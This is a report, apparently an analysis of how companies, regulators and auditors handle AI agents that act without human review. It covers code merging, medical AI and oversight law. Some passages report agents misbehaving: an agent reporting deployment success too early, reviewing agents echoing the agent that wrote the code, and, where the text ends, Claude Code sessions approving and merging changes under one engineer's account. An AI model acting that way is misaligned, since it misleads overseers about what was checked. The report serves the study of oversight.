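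Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, correcting mistakes slows a team much less than waiting for review. He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The policy also suits the product, which had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers, which limited the damage a bad change could do.

Under this policy, though, agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote its standards into the repository as rules and set background agents to look for violations. Most of the resulting fixes take less than a minute to review. Lopopolo reports no revert or incident rates, doesn't know how the code's structure will hold up over several years, and warns other teams not to assume that the approach will work for them without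 similar investment.

Later interviews explain how this came about. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the team had to learn to trust the quality of the agents' code when a third engineer joined and pull requests arrived faster than anyone could review them. This gave the team a reason to want an alternative to review, but it doesn't show that the alternative was good enough. The same account says output rose from 3.5 pull requests per engineer per week to 70. In February, however, Lopopolo gave the starting figure as 3.5 per day, which would make the increase about fourfold instead of twentyfold.

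In Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo says that most human review now happens after the merge, and that he samples the code to see where the agents are struggling. He also says that the agent writing the code at first accepted every comment from the automated reviewers, and some changes never reached a final version. The team told the reviewing agents to favour merging and leave out minor complaints, and it let the writing agent postpone or reject comments. This got changes merged, but it must also have let some faults through, and nobody has published how many.

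### Teams that keep a human release step

OpenAI's team kept one human check. The product is a desktop application, so merged code doesn't reach users automatically. A person decides when to prepare a new version and has to approve a short test of its main functions before it goes out. One person can check a version containing hundreds of merged changes in far less time than it would take to read each change. This check will catch an application that doesn't start, but probably not a wrong total on a rarely used screen.

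Ona, which sells coding agents, lets an AI agent approve a low-risk change but requires a person to merge it (Stark, 2026, *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*). A change is low-risk only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch database structure, message formats shared between services, infrastructure, access control or audit logging. Engineers can't classify their own changes, because they would be tempted to choose the easier route. Ona also treats switching to a different AI model as a material change to the policy, which a senior manager must approve.

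The human approval step adds little delay at Ona. The median wait for a first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes, and the number of changes merged in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149. Stark argues that the delay had come from waiting for approval, so Ona didn't need automatic merging to become faster. The step also ties each release to a named person.

The engineer's decision to merge does less to catch faults, since engineers apparently merge their own changes within minutes of the agent's approval, and the average developer now merges nearly five a day. Stark gives no revert or incident figures, so the effect of tripling output on quality is unknown. Ona decided to trust the agent partly because engineers had accepted 88% of its comments, which shows that the comments were useful but doesn't measure how many faults the agent missed.

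MewDesign, which sells an AI design tool, keeps much tighter control and lets only people merge code into the production branch or deploy it to production. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's five automated processes, which plan work, write code, review it, release it to a test environment and reconcile the records. A person approves the plan and then approves one exact version of the code for testing. Agents also cannot change payment logic, permissions or production data on their own.

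Pang and colleagues limit agents' authority mainly because approvals go out of date. Agents can change the code after a person has approved it, and approval of one version is no evidence about the next. An agent may also report success too early. A deployment service at MewDesign once accepted a request before the running program had changed, so the process now checks the running program. Pang and colleagues also distrust reviewing agents that share the writing agent's context, since they may only repeat its conclusions. They present the limits as deliberate and say that agents should get more authority only when there are stronger checks on their work.

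One episode shows how the version rule works. A person approved a version for testing at 13:52, and it was running in the test environment by 14:16. At 14:59, a review produced a new version. The system cancelled the earlier approval and test results, although the pull request was the same, so nobody had to judge whether the new version was close enough to the old one. An hour later, the reviewing agent looked at the new version and stopped because the automated tests still referred to an earlier state of the code.

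The system's main designer audited three days of records from July 2026, in which five pull requests reached the test stage. Three went on to test releases and two stopped. The audit is a demonstration and doesn't show that keeping people in charge of production prevents failures. But tying approval to an exact version takes little effort, and it is just as useful when the approver is a model. Meta's RADAR similarly considers only the latest version of a person's change.

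### Where the companies draw the line

| Company | What can merge without human approval | What still needs a person | Safety results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Changes that a model labels low-risk | Security, payments, data, infrastructure, very large changes | No reverts in 671 |
| Meta | Changes with a low risk score that an AI reviewer finds safe | Open-source and financial-reporting code, anything with a warning sign | A third of the usual reverts, a fiftieth of the incidents |
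| Intercom | Small changes that its agents approve | Changes that its agents won't approve | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Anthropic | Some changes outside the strictest codebases | Every change to certain codebases | None |
| OpenAI's team | Any change | Releasing a new version to users | None |
| Ona | Nothing, though AI approval is enough for low-risk changes | Every merge | None |
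| MewDesign | Changes to the test branch, after a person approves the version | Every production merge and deployment | One stale approval rejected |

Most of these companies sort changes by size and by what they touch. The Financial Times attributed a senior sign-off rule to Amazon that would instead have sorted changes by the author's rank and use of AI, but Amazon denies this. Several of the companies also had a period of observation before they automated. Similarly, Splice's risk classifier only gave advice at first, and Splice still required an engineer to review every pull request.

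Companies disagree about which changes are low-risk. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes* asks for a second person's review by default but waives it for low-risk changes that an AI has reviewed, including configuration changes and fixes to the automated jobs that build, test and release the code. Ona sends such changes to a person, which is safer because a small mistake in a testing job can switch off the checks that later changes depend on. Meta similarly blocks automated merging for any set of agent instructions with "test" in its name.

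Intercom and Ona both report that size limits encourage smaller changes, which are easier to check and undo. But an engineer or an agent could also split a risky change into pieces that each look harmless, and so get it past a rule that is applied to each pull request separately.

### What the results leave open

The published results support only the claim that, in repositories with good tests and quick rollback, engineers seldom revert small, routine changes, whether or not a person has read them. Nobody has published comparable results for harder changes.

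The follow-up periods were also short. Vercel's repository gets more than 400 pull requests a week, so its 1,184 low-risk changes could represent less than three weeks of work, and engineers may have had only days to find faults in the last of them. Intercom and Ona each reported on about four weeks. Reverts also rarely reveal faults that only make code harder to change later, which FrontierCode's maintainers often object to. OpenAI's Friday clean-up, which took a fifth of the team's working week, is the closest thing to a measure of how much work such faults create.

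Nearly all of these companies sell AI tools, and several sell the kind of tool they describe. Anthropic, for example, launched a set of agents in November that review pull requests on GitHub (Smith, 2026, *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*). Meta has less to gain directly because RADAR is an internal system, though it also develops AI models. Companies have little reason to write about trials that went badly, so the published accounts probably look better than the average attempt.

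A company could test whether skipping human review lets more faults through by choosing at random which eligible changes get reviewed. If engineers normally revert 0.4% of such changes, it would need about 5,800 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled without review. Vercel would need more than six months to collect that many, even if every change were eligible. Meta's system approves enough changes in a single day at its busiest, but engineers would still need weeks or months to find the faults.

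## Medical AI that acts without a clinician's check

Software companies mostly decide for themselves when to stop reviewing an agent's code, but makers of medical AI usually need permission from an outside authority. Patients bear the risk and can't inspect the system. Three uses of AI show what those authorities have accepted: screening eyes for diabetic damage, reporting normal chest X-rays and renewing prescriptions.

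### Diabetic eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Regular screening prevents most of the vision loss, but many patients miss it. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* attributes the missed screening to a shortage of specialists, patients not attending and doctors not referring patients.

IDx-DR lets a primary care clinic screen for diabetic retinopathy. A trained operator photographs the retina, and the software returns one of two results without a doctor reading the images first. If it detects more than mild disease, the patient is referred to an eye specialist. If the result is negative, the patient should come back in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

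The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018, after a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic images and cross-sectional scans of each retina, and a specialist reading centre graded the images. The trial therefore compared the software with a better examination than a primary care clinic could offer, rather than with an ordinary doctor's opinion.

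| Measure | Threshold set beforehand | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients detected) | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of other patients correctly cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | – | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

IDx-DR's sensitivity and specificity both beat their thresholds, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% threshold, so the true sensitivity could be below it too. Under the stricter rule that Chatrath and colleagues use, which requires the lower bound to exceed the threshold, IDx-DR would have passed on specificity but failed on sensitivity.

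The system missed about 25 of the 198 patients who had more than mild disease. At the trial's rate of disease (23.8%), roughly 4% of negative results would be wrong. This is tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient is due back in a year. Two annual screenings would miss only 1.6% of cases that were detectable both times if the misses were independent, but the true figure is probably higher because whatever caused the first miss may cause another. Some patients also won't come back. Still, many of these patients would otherwise have had no screening.

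The FDA permits IDx-DR only for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a copy of the agency's record. The software looks only for that disease, and at launch it used one model of camera. The FDA's rules for this type of device require the maker to describe how the camera affects performance and how the system handles operator mistakes.

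The maker ran a new study when it changed the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one image per eye and covers less of the retina. The researchers enrolled patients at eight primary care sites in 2023, registered their endpoints publicly and took advice from the FDA on the design. The new study is close to the requalification that Chatrath and colleagues recommend after any material change.

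The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. The company also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinician, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This makes sense because a primary care doctor who can't read a retinal image can't catch the software's mistakes. Other companies have followed with similar systems. EyeArt got FDA clearance in 2020, and in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three pivotal studies of AEYE-DS in more than 1,200 patients.

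### Chest X-rays that look normal

Some systems write the final report on a chest X-ray only when they classify the scan as normal, and send every other scan to a radiologist. Normal reports vary little, whereas abnormal ones must describe the finding and often recommend next steps. The restriction also leaves only one dangerous error, a missed finding. If the system wrongly flags a normal scan, a radiologist reads it as before and the hospital simply saves no time on it. The hospital can therefore set a very cautious threshold for classifying a scan as normal.

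In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial system on scans of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. They judged its results against the readings of three chest radiologists. The system flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal scans (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with critical findings. Radiologists' reports from ordinary practice identified 72.3% of the abnormal scans and 93.5% of the critical ones, though radiologists may deliberately omit trivial findings.

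To reach that sensitivity, the system could clear only 120 of the 429 normal scans, or 7.8% of all scans. It would also have cleared the ten abnormal scans it missed, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong. The error rate is this high because 72% of the scans were abnormal. If the system performed equally well where only 20% were abnormal, fewer than one in 100 of its normal reports would be wrong. A hospital therefore can't judge the risk from sensitivity alone and has to count the errors among the reports it would release.

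A second study by Plesner and colleagues, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), shows how much automation a hospital gains by accepting more misses. Of the 1,961 patients in the study, 1,231 had a scan with a notable finding.

| Sensitivity | Notable scans missed | Unremarkable scans cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | About 1 | 179 of 730 (24.5%) |
| 99.0% | About 12 | 344 of 730 (47.1%) |
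| 98.0% | About 25 | 385 of 730 (52.7%) |

Going from 99.9% to 99.0% nearly doubles the number of scans cleared, while the next step adds about 13 misses for only 41 more.

Plesner and colleagues also set the AI to the same sensitivity as the radiologists' original reports, 87.2%. At that setting, the AI missed critical findings on 27 scans, compared with 14 for the radiologists. Because the AI's misses were more often critical, it needed a sensitivity of about 95% to match the radiologists' rate of critical misses.

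In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit received a European CE mark for ChestLink, which reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The mark allows the company to sell the product for that purpose, but each hospital must decide whether it suits its own patients. Both Danish studies used old scans, so neither shows what happens to patients when only the software reads the image.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

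In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which a chatbot from Doctronic renews prescriptions. Normally only licensed professionals may do this, so the state agreed not to enforce certain rules during the trial. The pilot goes further than the other two cases because the chatbot's output supplies patients with medicine.

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it can authorise a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

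The signed contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), removes the physician in phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

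Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians would check the first 250 renewals in each drug class, but the contract sets a single count of 250 patients for all drugs. The approved list has 192 drugs in nine classes, so 250 per class would mean 2,250 reviewed renewals. Five of the drugs prevent blood clots, and if patients were spread evenly across the list, only six or seven of the first 250 would be taking one. Even a perfect record on so few patients would provide almost no evidence about the drugs that worry physicians most.

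The contract also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no required scores, so Utah can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. The researchers in the eye trial had to set their thresholds beforehand.

### What the pilot has found

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. Physicians were therefore still approving every renewal, so the pilot had not yet tested release without review. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon.

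In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second physician. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. The 97% figure is generous because it includes renewals the physicians disagreed about, so the second review could only raise it. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would ask for more information on about 65 of them, and about 22 would still lack either physician's support after the second review.

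The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of those escalations and called the others too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases. That would reduce unnecessary reviews, but the company would then have to requalify the system.

Utah officials say in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and that Doctronic's own analyses had found no disagreements above "minor-to-moderate risk". But in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had also found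 weaknesses that an attacker might exploit.

Agreement between the AI and its physician reviewers is a weak test of safety. Doctronic's own physicians review recommendations the AI has already made, which can lead to automation bias. If the patient forgets to mention a new diagnosis, the AI and the physician may both approve the renewal because neither knows about it. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued in June that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the tool misses important problems. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

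In a better test, outside physicians would review a sample of cases using each patient's full health record, without having seen the AI's answer. The sample would include extra patients on the riskier drugs, and the pass mark would be set beforehand.

### Missing records and risky drugs

Much of the argument about Doctronic concerns information the system may lack. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show a patient's latest kidney tests, blood pressure or hospital notes. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the full record or a free video appointment, but recommended that Doctronic offer both and let patients decline.

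The office argues that clinicians already renew prescriptions with limited information. Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors often lack a patient's earlier records. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help and could leave them without medicine, which is dangerous too.

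The memorandum acknowledges that this comparison is weak, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals treat. The comparison shows that ordinary care has the same information gap, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmless.

The pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the original list of eligible drugs included metformin, for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant, and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. Alan Smith, who chairs the state's medical board, told Perrone that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer, and that patients' conditions have often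 changed after six months.

The office responded by proposing to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list, and the state has since done so. For certain blood thinners and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, it proposed questions about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations. Any "yes" would go to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90. These rules target the specific ways a once-safe prescription becomes unsafe, and they don't depend on the AI's confidence.

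### Objections and liability

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that each refill needs a fresh clinical decision. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the concern about the first phase, but the board's objection applies most strongly to the later phases. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

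John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. Supporters of AI prescribing reply that doctors also have an economic interest in keeping the work. Both claims can be true, but neither establishes whether the system makes more mistakes than busy clinics make when they approve refill requests today.

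The FDA has not intervened in the dispute so far. It told Perrone that it had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought its permission. They regard the service as medical practice, which states regulate. Doctronic is gathering much of its evidence while the service is in use, whereas IDx-DR had to pass a federal review of its evidence first. Doctronic's main earlier study compared its diagnoses with doctors' in 500 telehealth consultations, but diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether a drug is still safe.

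Responsibility for a harmful renewal is also less clear than with IDx-DR. The contract preserves patients' right to sue but doesn't require insurance. According to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says courts have yet to work out who is liable. The state has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal if the clinician never dealt with the patient.

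Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state's AI office asked the company to delete the malpractice clause and lift the cap for renewals, and the state later reported that the terms had changed.

Utah is expanding the experiment nonetheless. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's pilot covers psychiatric drugs, and the company must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Doctronic's contract ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and could be extended once, by up to a year.

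### Comparing the safeguards

| | Eye screening | Normal chest X-rays | Prescription renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that matters most | Missed disease | Missed finding | Renewing a drug that is no longer safe |
| Evidence before unreviewed release | Trial against expert grading, with thresholds set first | Studies of old scans against expert readings | Physicians' agreement with the first 250 patients' renewals |
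| Checks after release | New screening in 12 months | None tested in the Danish studies | Review of all decisions, then 5–10% a month |
| Route to a human | Every positive result goes to a specialist | Every scan not judged normal goes to a radiologist | The AI, patient or pharmacist can call in a physician |

The eye and X-ray systems release a result without a specialist's check only when they find no sign of disease. Anyone they flag as possibly ill sees a specialist or has one read the scan, so false alarms get corrected. Doctronic's system instead releases its approvals of prescription renewals and sends its refusals to physicians. A pharmacist still sees each renewal, marked as AI-generated, and can question it, but may have no more of the patient's medical record than the AI did.

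The timing of later checks also matters. A yearly eye test suits a disease that develops over years. Doctronic's monthly sample would leave at least 90% of renewals unread, and a reviewer might not see a bad one until the patient had taken most of a 30-day supply. That delay hardly matters for a vitamin, but a patient on a blood thinner could have a serious bleed in that time. Physicians could instead keep reviewing every blood-thinner renewal before release and sample only the low-risk drugs.

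## What law and auditors require of human review

Medical regulators decide product by product whether software may act without a clinician. Outside medicine, most organisations follow general rules. The EU's AI Act will require makers of certain systems to design them so that a person can oversee them. Data protection law gives people rights when a machine makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement. Audits of software companies require a controlled process for changes but let the company decide who approves each change.

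An agent that fixes layout bugs usually has to meet only auditors' requirements for human review. An agent that screens job applicants is already subject to data protection law, and the AI Act's oversight rules will apply to it from late 2027.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The oversight duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A typical coding agent belongs to neither group.

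Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system in a safe state.

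Nothing in this list requires a person to approve each output before release. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so being able to watch and interrupt the system may be enough in some cases but not others. The ability to reverse outputs is little help when a system takes irreversible actions, and the provider of such a system would struggle to justify supervising it only after the fact.

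The duty concerning automation bias is new in law and may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the context in which people use it cause the bias. An authority would also need to know the right decision to prove that an overseer relied too heavily on a system, and for many decisions about people the right one is unknown. In experiments, people missed faults largely because the faults were rare or the display left out key facts, so awareness of the bias may not help much.

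*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of bad outputs that an overseer must stop, so an overseer could have every ability it lists and still stop only a few of them. A provider could measure that share by planting faults, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this.

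The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who must clear hundreds of cases a day and needs a manager's permission to reject one would probably lack the authority and support.

Article 14 is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, so either can block a wrong match. If each independently rejects 60% of wrong matches, together they reject 84%. If each rejects only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, together they reject about 25%. Both combined rates would be lower if the checks weren't separate and the second person saw the first one's answer.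 A large exemption covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. The exemption applies when EU or national law considers the two-person requirement disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. A company could therefore avoid the duties for years by launching early and changing little. For products built on language models, how long the exemption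 lasts will depend largely on whether switching to a new model counts as a significant change.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

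*SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 through some arrangements in which an employee signs off on whatever the machine recommends. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the decisions.

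The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the third condition, the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. The CJEU concluded that when a score plays a determining role in whether someone gets credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

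The German court had pointed out that OQ would otherwise have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The agency would know how it had calculated the score but would have no duty to explain it as an automated decision, while the bank would have that duty but not the information.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

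The judgment shifts attention from whether a person reviews the model's output to how much that output determines the result. It sets no figure for how often the reviewer must depart from the output, and a figure would be hard to justify. If staff follow a score in 98% of cases, they may be rubber-stamping it, or the score may be right that often. A bank could tell which by giving staff some cases with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they catch.

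In November 2025, the European Commission proposed GDPR amendments that included a change to this article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the article's current structure, which is a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states appears to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

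### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK moved away from the prohibition on 5 February 2026, when Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information, such as health data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

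These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can also issue regulations that settle particular cases. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can have real influence before the decision applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it.

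The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A permission prompt that someone approves without reading would pass this test because that person could have rejected the result, but it should fail the test that applies to everyone else.

California's test is more specific. The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027.

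| | United Kingdom | California |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Any with a legal or similarly significant effect | Finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare |
| When a person's involvement counts | The person has real influence beforehand, and the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision (the ICO's interpretation) | The person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision |
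| What people get when it doesn't count | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | Notice beforehand, an explanation on request and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |

Suppose a trained loan officer has authority to overrule a model but sees only its score, and handles 200 applications in a seven-hour day, about two minutes each. Under California's rules, this would not count as human involvement, because the officer doesn't analyse any other relevant information. In the UK, the lender could argue that the officer has the competence and authority to change the result, but would have trouble showing that the officer has real influence over it. California's test is easier to audit, since an auditor can see what information the officer opened, but the UK's is harder to satisfy with a checklist. Neither test specifies what share of the model's errors the officer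 must catch.

Organisations also have to identify the right decision before they can tell whether a person was involved in it. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from March, gives the example of a hospital system that sorts patients by predicted urgency. A doctor eventually sees each patient, but the sorting is an automated decision if nobody is meaningfully involved in it. The ICO has yet to finalise this guidance, which ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still called forthcoming in November.

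LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public bodies, explains that human review has two roles in UK law. Review before a decision is made can mean that the rules on automated decisions don't apply to it, while review afterwards is a safeguard for people who receive an automated decision.

The second role protects far fewer people. Suppose a lender's system refuses 10,000 applicants, 200 of them wrongly, and one in ten of those 200 contests the refusal. Even a perfect reviewer would correct only 20 mistakes, leaving the other 180 in place. But the reviewer's task is easier. If 80 people who were rightly refused also contest, 20% of the reviewer's cases are mistakes, compared with 2% of all refusals, and people are better at finding faults when they are more common. A lender that relies on this safeguard should still audit a sample of uncontested refusals.

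### Singapore's voluntary framework for agents

The rules so far concern particular uses of AI or decisions about individuals. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addressed agents directly in January 2026 with its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can access and do, and to require human approval at defined checkpoints, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also advises auditing whether human oversight remains effective, because people may come to trust an agent that has been reliable.

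This advice is close to what the evidence on reviewers supports, since it reserves approval for a few important actions and calls for reviewers to be tested. But the framework itself sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Their other legal duties still apply, and an agent's autonomy is no defence. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports that the ICO warned in October that companies remain responsible for personal data under British data protection law even when an AI system acts autonomously.

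### What a SOC 2 audit requires

A SOC 2 audit is the outside check on most of the code changes that companies now merge without review. An independent accountant assesses a company's controls over security and related matters, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. No general law requires the audit, but business customers often ask for the report before they share data.

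Criterion CC8.1 is that a company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes" to meet its objectives. It does not mention a human reviewer or any second person. The company chooses a control that satisfies the criterion, such as approval by someone other than the author, and the auditor checks whether the control is suitable and whether the company followed it.

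Vercel relies on this flexibility, arguing that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, not manual peer review specifically. Its head of governance, risk and compliance, Kacee Taylor, helped design the risk labels, and Vercel reports that it remained SOC 2 compliant throughout the trial. It also claims that its records have improved, because every change now has a written risk assessment, while many human approvals used to leave only a click.

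Intercom involved its auditors, Schellman, before expanding automated approval, to confirm that the process and its records met SOC 2 and several other standards, including HIPAA, the US law on health data. Intercom labels every change its agents approve and logs it with the review comments, test results and merge. It says an auditor gets the same evidence whether a person or an AI approved the change.

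Both accounts come from the companies, and neither includes an auditor's own opinion. They are consistent with the wording of CC8.1, so an openly documented automated approval can probably satisfy the criterion. Satisfying it doesn't show that the automated approval is as good a safeguard as the one it replaced, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its process without measuring how many bad changes the process stops.

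The claim that the evidence is the same is also open to objection. Many companies use approval to separate duties, so that no single person can write a change and put it into production. Manji (2026) explains in *Who Approved This?* that under these controls, an approval counts as evidence that a second person examined the change. If a model approves the change instead, the record may contain the same fields, but the author may be the only person who understands the change or can answer questions about it. A longer written rationale doesn't fix this, since a model can document a change that no person has read.

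Human approval often fell short of that ideal too, as the hurried approvals at Vercel suggest. The worst case is an approval by a model that looks as though it came from a person. If the record openly attributes the approval to a model, the auditor at least knows what kind of check took place.

### Agent approvals under a person's name

Manji is the technical lead and one of three engineers at Bashi AI, a London start-up. Its product reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos for investment funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. For CC8.1, it chose a common control under which a change could enter the main codebase only after an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test had passed.

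Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed colleagues' pull requests, and another merged approved changes. They all used Manji's GitHub account rather than their own, and that account had permission to approve changes, merge them and alter the rules that protected the codebase.

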